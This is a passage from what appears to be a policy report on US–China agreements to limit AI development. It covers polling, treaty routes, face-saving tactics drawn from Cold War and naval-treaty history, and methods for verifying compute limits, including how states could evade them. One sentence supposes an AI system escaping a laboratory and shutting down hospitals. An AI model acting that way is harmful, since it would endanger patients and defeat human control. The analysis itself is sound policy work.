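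Clear wording therefore helps with credibility at home as well as with verification. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no published text that citizens can compare with what their leaders later do, so either president could probably break it without losing much public support.

### What Americans want from AI policy

Polls suggest that many Americans would welcome some slowdown. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) reports an AP–NORC poll in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right, and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

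Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* presented the choice more directly. Of the 1,001 registered voters it surveyed in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries such as China.

People who want AI to slow down may still oppose an agreement with China, especially after a month of television advertisements about Chinese inspectors. Few people may follow the details. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010 in which most Americans supported New START, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. Such broad but shallow support gives a president some freedom to negotiate, but it may not put much pressure on a reluctant senator.

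Party and age also affect opinion. About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP–NORC poll thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Responsible Statecraft cites a Manhattan Institute survey in which 45 per cent of Republicans under 50 saw China as a country to cooperate with and 24 per cent saw it as an adversary. Among Republicans over 65, the figures were 18 and 67 per cent.

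Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, so if he endorsed a limit, voters might see it as a concession from a hawk. But in the AP–NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI, and Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted in 2018 that he would have a hawk's advantage in talks with North Korea.

### A treaty, an agreement or an understanding

A president has several ways to commit the United States, and the easier ones tend to produce weaker commitments.

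| Route | Who must approve | Example | How it can end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | INF Treaty, 93 votes to 5 | The president withdraws, as Trump did in 2019 |
| Executive agreement with a vote in Congress | A majority in each house | SALT I's missile limits, 88–2 and 329–7 | It expires, or the United States withdraws |
| Leaders' understanding | Only the leaders | Trump and Xi on military AI, 2026 | Either leader ignores or denies it |

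Presidents make many executive agreements without a vote in Congress. But under a 1961 law, the president needs a treaty or an act of Congress to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers would probably argue about whether a commercial training run counts as an armament.

The 2015 Iran deal was a political commitment, not a treaty. It survived in the Senate with only 42 supporters because its opponents fell two votes short of the 60 needed to advance a resolution against it. Trump withdrew from it less than three years later. A treaty would have been harder to abandon politically, but Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved with 93 votes.

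For AI, the choice also affects whether the United States could carry out its side of an agreement. Private companies run the largest training runs, and an understanding between presidents gives officials no new power to stop them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main group of experts in testing advanced models, relies on voluntary arrangements with the companies. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified testing before release, but that is also voluntary.

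The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because American courts would enforce the rules on American companies while the Communist Party helped its own members to ignore them. This is a reasonable objection to a treaty without verification, but a weaker one if the American limit starts only after inspectors have begun work in China. Congress could write that condition into the law that gives officials power over the companies.

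The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* objects to any enforceable limit because other countries could use American restraint to catch up. It supports talks about crises and shared concerns, but warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the ban on biological weapons also began with talks. No timetable for inspections would resolve the paper's objection, which is to the limit itself.

### Who has to agree in China

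Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. An unelected leader has less need to persuade voters, so a dove in that position can pursue better relations. The senior officials who can constrain such a leader are usually well informed about foreign affairs, and a hawkish reputation does little to reassure them. Goldfien's two cases, Reagan with Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat, both paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove. Trump might fit the role of elected hawk, but Xi is unlikely to fit that of unelected dove.

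Chinese negotiators have to satisfy powerful officials and agencies at home. According to the Asia Society, the foreign and commerce ministries can take part in talks but can't direct the armed forces, the security agencies or the economic planners. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, influences the regulator that approves generative AI services. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, has a growing role in data centres and chips. The armed forces have their own channel for following commercial AI and reporting on its military uses.

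Which steps China could take first depends partly on whose cooperation each one needs. The foreign ministry could probably help to run a hotline without needing much from other agencies. A baseline declaration of chips would need information from state planners, companies and perhaps the armed forces. Companies have reportedly resisted the National Data Administration's attempts just to list their data. Inspections would need the consent of security officials, whose job is to keep foreigners out of the sites that inspectors would visit.

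An American offer might help win over some of these officials. Planners who want advanced chips could come to support a deal if the chips arrived early, while security officials would bear most of the burden once inspectors came. If inspections came before the chips, the planners would have less reason to defend the agreement against the security officials. Xi could presumably overrule any of these groups, but he would then depend on them for accurate declarations.

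The Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce a mix of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms control treaty. It also points to weaknesses in Washington, where the White House removed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic.

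### A deal after a disaster

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, expect a crisis to bring Trump and Xi together more quickly. Their company wrote a government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk in 2024, and they have since interviewed arms control negotiators about a US–China treaty. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty was "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly accident involving AI to lead to direct talks between the two leaders, such as a month-long blackout that affects 93 million people and kills two million.

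"Non-starter" may be too strong, since the Senate approved the INF Treaty and START I with more than 90 votes each, though both came from Republican presidents in a less divided era. The idea that fear can speed up agreement has better support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that the hotline agreement and the partial test ban came within about nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, after years of fruitless nuclear negotiations. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* similarly argues that sudden shocks have done more than long debates to bring new technologies under control.

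Shocks can also destroy an agreement, as the events of 1979 did to SALT II. Leaders in Washington and Moscow were frightened of nuclear war in 1962, but in 1979 Americans were mainly angry with Iran and the Soviet Union. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and shut down American hospitals, many Americans might blame China more than AI, which would make it harder to win support for a deal. A working incident channel could help if the two governments used it to establish quickly that the event was an accident.

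The partial test ban also came quickly because governments had prepared for it. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft in August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, and they already had instruments that could detect atmospheric tests. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks.

Two presidents in the middle of an AI crisis would have little comparable verification equipment. Jeremie Harris said that the technology to confirm a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not yet exist. The two leaders would probably have to announce a halt first and work out how to check it afterwards, which is the order most likely to alarm sceptics at home once the initial fear had passed.

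Governments can do much of the preparation without asking anyone to approve a limit. They can test monitoring equipment, draft a short agreement and find out which laws would let them stop a company's training run. If the equipment were ready, the presidents could announce a 60-day halt and make any extension depend on the first readings. Without it, Trump would have to ask Americans to trust that China was complying, possibly while many of them blamed China for the disaster.

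## How can leaders make concessions without appearing to give in?

A leader may turn down a good deal because accepting it would look like backing down. Negotiators try to prevent this by face-saving, or arranging a concession so that it doesn't signal weakness or inferior status. The sociologist Erving Goffman, quoted in Ho (1976), defined face as the positive social value a person claims through the role others think he is playing. Since face depends on what an audience sees, a government can often protect it by changing the date, wording or source of an announcement.

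Better terms can outweigh the political damage of appearing to surrender, while a change in how the deal is announced can reduce that damage. In the earlier example, an exchange of concessions left each government 5 points better off. Suppose one leader refuses because appearing to surrender would do 7 points of political damage. The other side could offer another 3 points of real concessions. Or, giving up almost nothing, it could agree to announce both concessions in one statement, which might reduce the damage to 3 points.

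### Bargaining in front of an audience

In 1968, the psychologist Bert Brown tested how much people will sacrifice to save face. An actor working for him exploited volunteers in a bargaining game. An audience then told some volunteers they looked foolish and weak, and told others they looked good. The humiliated volunteers were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though retaliating reduced their own earnings, according to *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* (Johnson, 1971).

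Johnson's own experiment tested threats. Twenty male students each raced an opponent, again an actor, across a map towards prizes of 3,000, 1,000 or 300 points. When a student headed for the largest prize, the opponent threatened to fine him 3,000 points if he went there, enough to wipe out his winnings. When a man plotted the moves on a wall map, nine of ten students obeyed at once and the tenth obeyed later. When a woman plotted them, which Johnson expected to make the students more concerned about how they came across, only two of ten obeyed at once, four obeyed later and four never did.

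Johnson concluded that it is wiser to make threats in private. That is plausible, but nobody in the experiment received a private threat, because both groups played in front of an observer. Each group also had only ten students.

A third party can make it easier to concede. Pruitt and Johnson (1970), in *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation*, studied 96 undergraduates and found that they made substantial concessions when a mediator suggested a settlement halfway between the two positions. The suggestion also made them feel less personally weak for conceding, presumably because accepting a mediator's idea feels different from giving way to an opponent.

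Expecting a mediator can make people more stubborn. *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior* (Johnson and Tullar, 1972) found that bargainers with a strong need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention. Those who expected intervention may have been waiting for someone else to propose the concession. If so, a mediator would do best to arrive late and with little notice.

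### Which justifications help Chinese leaders

Heads of government have advisers and far more at stake than students, and their audience is a whole country. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment on this larger audience in China. The experiment presented a hypothetical conflict with Japan and compared approval of a leader who simply made concessions with approval of a leader whose concessions came with one of five justifications or circumstances.

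Approval rose above the baseline when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the harm conflict would do to its development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks, when the leader backed down under American military threats. Quek and Johnston warn that American pressure on Beijing to retreat could therefore make it harder for Beijing to do so.

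The other side can also supply the justification for a concession. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, found that an opponent could reduce the public disapproval a leader faces for backing down by offering reassurance, appealing to a shared norm, or making a threat of its own. The finding about threats is hard to reconcile with the Chinese survey, in which American threats did harm, so a negotiator would be safer relying on reassurance or shared norms.

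According to *To war or not to war*, a later study of a dispute between Japan and China, earlier experiments had found that leaders could improve their approval by justifying a retreat, but none had described the disputed territory as changing hands. This matters for arms control because an AI limit would require a country to give something up, such as a planned training run or the secrecy of a data centre, and people may be less forgiving of a visible loss.

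If the Chinese results carry over, Xi could most easily defend inspections as a way to keep AI under human control and protect China's development. He would find them harder to defend if Washington had just tightened its chip restrictions and appeared to have won inspections as a result. However, Quek and Johnston tested military threats, and economic pressure may cause less resentment.

### The missiles in Turkey

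In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. It had 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, within range of Moscow. On 27 October, Khrushchev publicly demanded their removal in exchange for withdrawing his missiles from Cuba. Kennedy told his advisers that most people would consider this a fair trade. The Jupiters were already obsolete, but giving them up publicly would have looked like sacrificing an ally's defences under threat.

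Kennedy's public reply offered only a promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles under UN supervision. That evening, his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove the Jupiters within four or five months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced his withdrawal the next morning. When Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev recording the private promise, Robert Kennedy handed it back, saying that such a document might surface and damage his career.

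American crews took down the last Jupiters in Turkey in April 1963. By then, submarines carrying newer Polaris missiles had begun patrolling the Mediterranean, so Washington could describe the removal as modernisation. Earlier that year, the secretaries of state and defence had assured congressional committees that there was no deal. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his death, mentioned the conversation but presented it as less than a bargain. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted 20 years later that he had hidden how explicit the promise was.

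The secrecy helped Kennedy much more than Khrushchev. Khrushchev could tell his public that he had saved Cuba from invasion, but he couldn't mention the Jupiters. China's leaders accused him of capitulating, and his handling of Cuba was one of many things his colleagues complained about when they removed him in 1964.

Khrushchev had some reason to trust Kennedy's private promise to remove the Jupiter missiles. They stood above ground at known sites, so Soviet intelligence could check whether they were gone. The delay was short, and Kennedy lost little by keeping his word. If he had broken it, Moscow could have published its own account of the conversation, although without a signed letter many Americans would have believed his denial.

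It's less clear whether the promise ended the crisis. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali concluded from Soviet records that Khrushchev had decided to accept Kennedy's public terms before he received Dobrynin's report of the promise. The case is therefore better evidence that two governments can carry out a secret exchange than that the exchange was needed to end the crisis.

Kennedy apparently had another plan in reserve. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, said in 1987 that they had prepared a statement for the UN secretary-general, U Thant, to issue, proposing that both sides remove their missiles. A former UN official in New York would have given it to Thant on a signal from Washington. Kennedy could then have accepted a request from the United Nations instead of a demand from Moscow. The evidence for this plan is Rusk's memory, and nobody knows whether Kennedy would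 have used it.

### The Washington Naval Conference

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, took almost the opposite approach when he opened the Washington Naval Conference on 12 November 1921. The United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive new battleships. Delegates expected a ceremonial welcome, but Hughes publicly proposed that the three countries scrap 66 large warships and stop building new ones for ten years. He listed the 30 American ships first, then the British and Japanese ones.

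A public proposal might have provoked the same defiance as the threats in Johnson's experiment. It probably helped that Hughes began with his own country's sacrifice, which was the largest, and based the cuts on each navy's existing strength. The offer also gave up less than it appeared to, since half the American ships were unfinished and Congress was reluctant to pay for them.

Hughes's formula gave Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage. Japanese naval experts wanted 70 per cent, partly because they thought unfinished ships should not count. Some of them also thought the lower figure would write national inferiority into a treaty. In December, Japan accepted 60 per cent as part of a package with two other provisions.

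The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty restricted new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. This mainly improved Japan's terms, because it restored security that Japan had lost by accepting a lower ratio of capital ships than the United States.

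The second let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping as unfinished. Japan said the ship was complete, and the public was attached to it, reportedly in part because schoolchildren had donated towards its construction. Japan scrapped an older ship instead. To preserve the balance, the United States finished two more powerful battleships and Britain built two, and both scrapped older vessels. Letting Japan save face over one ship therefore left all three navies with more modern firepower than Hughes had proposed.

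Japan was also under pressure to settle, because it was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy. American codebreakers were reading the delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if it had to, so Hughes could safely insist on that figure. The *Mutsu* and the fortification clause made the lower ratio easier to defend in Tokyo, but Japan might have accepted it in return for smaller concessions.

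The Washington treaty limited battleships for more than a decade, but resentment of the ratio grew in the Japanese navy. At a second conference in London in 1930, the United States won the right to 18 heavy cruisers against Japan's 12, then agreed to delay building the last three so that Japan would stay near 70 per cent for most of the new treaty's life. Many Japanese officers still saw the London treaty as a humiliation, and that November a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Japan's plans for expansion in Asia contributed to its withdrawal, but so did its naval officers' refusal to accept the status the ratio gave them.

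AI negotiators could face the same problem. If each country's total computing power were capped in proportion to what it has now, the agreement would put China's lower rank in writing. The same ceiling on every training run would treat the two countries as equals, but it would also take away more of the leader's advantage, so it would change the terms as well as the appearance. Trump would have trouble accepting that loss. After the September 2026 summit, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was "leading China by a lot," according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026).

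### Two names for one dialogue

The two governments had already found a way around a smaller question of status, over what to call AI. On 22 September, Trump announced that his administration would call it "super intelligence". After his talks with Xi, he wrote that Xi had seemed to like the term (The Straits Times, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*).

The American announcement established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese one established a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both passages, which otherwise match almost word for word. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China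 respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This reply avoided contradicting Trump without committing China to using the term.

Using two names did little harm because Trump meant "superintelligence" (SI) to replace "AI" everywhere. Two names could cause trouble in a treaty, since researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A government could later argue that a limit on "SI" did not cover its current models. Negotiators could keep both names in the title and define the limit by a number, such as 10^26 operations.

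The dates also differed slightly. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one, so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American text. The two governments' accounts of the May summit in Beijing differed more seriously. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the White House mentioned rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, but China's main diplomatic account did not. The forum's two names are easy to reconcile, but an outsider can't tell from one government's announcement what the other has promised.

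Separate announcements also let each government describe the purpose of the talks in its own way. Xi spoke of guarding together against the misuse of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance," according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Both governments could defend the same talks at home, but each has also told its public something that the other might find hard to accept in a binding text.

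### Choosing a device

| Device | Example | How it saves face | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous announcement | The naval package of December 1921 | Neither side appears to yield first | Everyone can see what each side paid |
| Separate statements | The September 2026 readouts | Each leader can use words that suit the audience at home | The commitments may differ |
| Delay between linked concessions | The Jupiters, 1962–63 | The later concession looks unrelated | One side performs first and has to wait |
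| Neutral proposer | Kennedy's reported UN plan | Each side agrees with a third party, not its rival | Both have to accept the proposer |
| Ambiguous wording | The undefined "incidents" of 2026 | Each side can prefer its own reading | The dispute returns when someone has to apply the words |

A delay also tempts the side that performs last to break its word. The temptation was small with 15 obsolete missiles but would be much greater with a large, valuable shipment of chips.

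A neutral proposer might help Xi more than Trump. UN mediation raised approval in Quek and Johnston's survey, but an American president whose science adviser rejects global governance could lose support by accepting a UN plan. A joint group of American and Chinese engineers might suit both leaders better, because it could test the equipment and recommend a limit on technical grounds, and neither president would have to adopt the other's proposal.

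### What secrecy costs

Suppose China and the United States privately agree that China will admit inspectors to several data centres and the United States will ease chip controls five months later. China loses 4 points by admitting the inspectors and gains 6 if it gets the chips. If the United States announces its commitment publicly and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it, China gains 1.4 points on average. If secrecy reduces that chance to 60 per cent, China loses 0.4 points on average and should refuse. Keeping the commitment secret to protect Trump from looking weak could therefore make the deal unacceptable to Xi.

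Secrecy might make a promise less likely to be kept. Citizens can't punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard, so the audience costs that Tomz and others measured would not apply. A successor may also not know about the promise. Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's vice president, was not in the small group that approved the secret promise to remove Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and he apparently never learned of it. If Kennedy had died before the missiles were removed in April 1963, Moscow would have had to persuade Johnson to honour a promise that Kennedy's administration had denied making.

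An unwritten promise is also difficult to verify when its terms are vague. Both sides knew what removing the Jupiter missiles meant. But while Bessent said Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI at their Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, no text has been published, so an inspector would have no agreed rule to check. Publishing a text would bind both leaders more tightly, but each would have to defend its wording at home.

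### What could stay private after inspections begin

The two governments could keep the negotiating history private indefinitely, including who first suggested inspections and which threat or favour persuaded the other side. They could also withhold the addresses of data centres and the inspectors' detailed reports. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged much more detailed information about their weapons than they released to the public.

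The limit itself would have to be public, at least in the United States. Private companies can't obey a limit they don't know about, and large companies would have to explain a cancelled training run to their investors. Chinese officials could give confidential orders more easily, so a secret limit would worry Americans more than a published one. The start date and the inspectors' rights of access would also be hard to hide, because hundreds of people at the inspected sites would know about them.

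A link between inspections and chip sales might stay secret for a few months. The new sales would soon appear in a chipmaker's accounts, but outsiders could not be sure what had prompted them, much as the public did not connect the removal of the Jupiter missiles with the Cuban crisis. The link would be harder to hide from Congress, because a 1972 law requires the executive branch to send it the text of international agreements. Sensitive agreements can go to the foreign affairs committees in secret, which would spare both presidents a public argument about who had given in and leave a written record for their successors.

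The first complaint about a violation could also be private. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union created a commission to discuss compliance with their missile agreements privately. It gave each side a chance to explain or quietly correct a problem, although critics in Washington thought it let Moscow avoid blame. An AI agreement could allow 14 days for a private answer before either side made an accusation public. A much longer period would be risky, because a government could finish a 100-day training run before the private talks ended.

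## How soon could compliance with AI limits be checked?

A rule that gives a government 14 days to answer a complaint is useful only if someone notices the violation in time to complain. Within months, governments could start some of the necessary checks, such as counting the chips in a declared data centre. Checking that those chips are not secretly training a model is much harder, and nobody has yet demonstrated a way to do it at the scale of a real data centre.

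*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible evidence into six layers. One comes from security features built into AI chips. Two come from devices attached to the chips: network taps, which copy the data passing between machines, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three come from whistleblowers, staff interviewed by inspectors, and spies. These human layers need little preparation. A determined state could probably evade the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

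*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each measure would take to design and install. Scher and Thiergart assumed worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they had low confidence in most of their estimates. The lead times below are therefore closer to minimums than to forecasts. The longer figure in the last row comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

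| Measure | What goes in | What it can prove | What else it reveals | Lead time | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite and power data | Images, heat readings, electricity records | A large data centre exists | Other industrial sites | Under 1 year for satellites | Small or disguised sites |
| Chip inventory | Factory counts, sales records, owners' declarations | Who should have how many chips | A country's total computing power | Under 1 year for a registry | Older and smuggled chips |
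| On-site inspection | Inspectors, cameras, guarded exits | Declared chips are present, or switched off | Layout and equipment | Under 2 years for continuous monitoring | What running chips are doing |
| Data-centre monitoring | Network taps, power sensors, repeated calculations | Actual work matches declared work | When and how hard the site works | 1–3 years for sensors, 1–5 for repeating calculations | Little testing against a hostile state |
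| Self-reporting chips | Secure processors and secret keys | What each chip did, or where it is | Possibly the work itself | 2–5 years for add-on devices, 5½–8 for new chips | Hidden flaws in the chips |

### Finding sites from outside

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, and their images reveal large data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. One image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below.

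A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records are also ambiguous, because a steady load of 10 megawatts might come from a data centre, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would falsely suggest AI training.

These limits also assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret government site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger sites would be hard to hide.

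### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than buildings, because several small sites can work together on one training run. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so monitors could count new chips as they leave the factory.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. The training run of 10^26 operations described earlier needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days, so a million chips would be enough for more than 30 such runs at once.

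Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. A chip could help prove its location by replying to servers in known places, since a very fast reply means it is nearby. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years. The check would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key, because another machine could then answer in its place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests developing such checks for export controls first, which would test them for later agreements. However, China may be slow to trust a device that the United States first used to enforce its chip restrictions.

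### Sending people in

Inspectors could already visit declared data centres, check a random sample of chips against a registry and install cameras. They could also confirm that chips were unplugged, which is strong evidence but means the owner loses the use of them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, concluded in August 2026 that governments wanting a reliable agreement at once would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns.

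A less drastic option is to restrict the cables between chips. Inspectors could have the chips arranged in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this would take one or two years and would not require reading the owner's code. Newer training methods that need less communication could get around this restriction.

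Staff may know about violations that no camera would show. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it before it ends. If 200 people know and decide independently, there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one will report it. If only 20 know, the chance is about 18 per cent. A government could lower it much further by picking a small, loyal team and frightening its members.

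### Watching chips at work

To let a data centre keep working, inspectors need a way to check what it is doing without learning its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every wire that carries information in or out. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft, Machine Intelligence Research Institute) builds a fuller design around the same idea.

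The taps convert the traffic into cryptographic fingerprints and send only those to the other country. The owner keeps the original data on site. Later, the inspecting country picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a sealed room. Each side's computers there repeat the calculation and check whether the result fits what the owner declared. If their findings match, the computers release a short verdict.

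Random checks work well against large violations. If 1 per cent of a site's jobs were illegal, repeating 500 jobs would have a more than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one job in 10,000 were illegal, the chance would be about 5 per cent. A faulty machine could also cause a mismatch, so the two countries would need an agreed procedure for telling faults from deception. According to the draft, deployment should take weeks or months, but this is a design requirement, not an estimate. The design also does not cover hidden data centres, so it would have to be used alongside chip inventories and intelligence.

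Power sensors are simpler and reveal less. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector fitted to permitted work flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows of training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the detector found all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

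This result is encouraging, but the test was small. The model had 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could, however, ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips behaving oddly at the same time.

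A cheat could also corrupt the sample of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training (90 seconds in total) to 340 windows of permitted work, detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero, and the detector gave no sign of the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise this calibration at least as closely as the monitoring that followed.

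Larger tests have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two of them. Amodo's pilot repeats calculations on a rack of H200s, and a government-funded team is trying to fool a set of H100 servers at the start-up Lucid Computing. These are the builders' own descriptions, but the government-funded team controls the test plan at Lucid and publishes its failures, which should make its results more useful than a demonstration. An optimistic count by IFP found barely 50 people in the world working on this kind of technology.

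### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could in principle count its own operations and sign the total. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this kind of activity, but they are designed for finding faults, and the chip's owner could probably alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, then another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips.

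Two rival governments would also have to trust the same chip. Cankaya mentions a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. The change would have been hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. A separate security processor in a tamper-proof case might be ready sooner because engineers could add it to existing chips, but each government would still worry that the other had hidden something in it.

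### Three clocks

Negotiators have to consider how long a verification system takes to build, how long it then takes to detect a violation, and how long the limit remains useful as AI improves. A system that detects violations quickly doesn't help if it is ready only after the limit has become obsolete.

The owner can copy and hide a finished model, so detection has to come early enough to stop the training run. Suppose the run takes 100 days, the accused government has 14 days to answer privately, and the other side needs another 30 days to agree on a response. Someone then has to detect the run by day 56. Kimpson's probe would easily meet that deadline at a declared site, but an undeclared site would have no probe, and discovery might depend on a satellite pass, a sales record or an engineer who reports the run.

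As a pause continues, countries may have less time to respond to cheating, even if they discover it promptly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that both stop developing stronger AI but keep adding computing power. A follower that cheats later therefore has more computing power to use. In the paper's example, a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it broke the agreement on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years.

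A shorter response time means the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. In the example, after 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the cost of monitoring doesn't include the secrets it might expose. Still, the mechanism is plausible and suggests that a long pause would be easier to sustain if it also slowed the construction of data centres.

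### Why a compute threshold wears out

A limit on training compute assumes that dangerous models need a lot of it, which becomes less true as developers find more efficient methods. Chips also do about 1.6 times more work per unit of electricity each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, as in the missile-treaty comparison, the electricity needed would fall by a factor of 3.2 a year. A run that takes 40 megawatts today would take 10 megawatts in about 14 months, and satellites might no longer find the site. A developer trying to cheat could get down to 10 megawatts sooner by spreading today's run over 400 days.

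Lowering the threshold each year to compensate would bring in smaller sites that are harder to find. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. In the proposals they compare, the thresholds for outright bans already range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation after training. A model might spend an hour on a problem instead of a minute, or try 100 solutions and keep the best. None of this counts towards its training compute. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover such use, along with further training after the main run. Inspectors would then have to examine the everyday use of many more chips, so restricting some chips to answering questions would no longer be enough.

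Progress can also come from better ideas, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out. For example, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully assess this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If METR is right, a cap on the size of training runs would have done little to prevent the speed-up, but a limit on how many AI systems a company could run as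 researchers might have prevented it.

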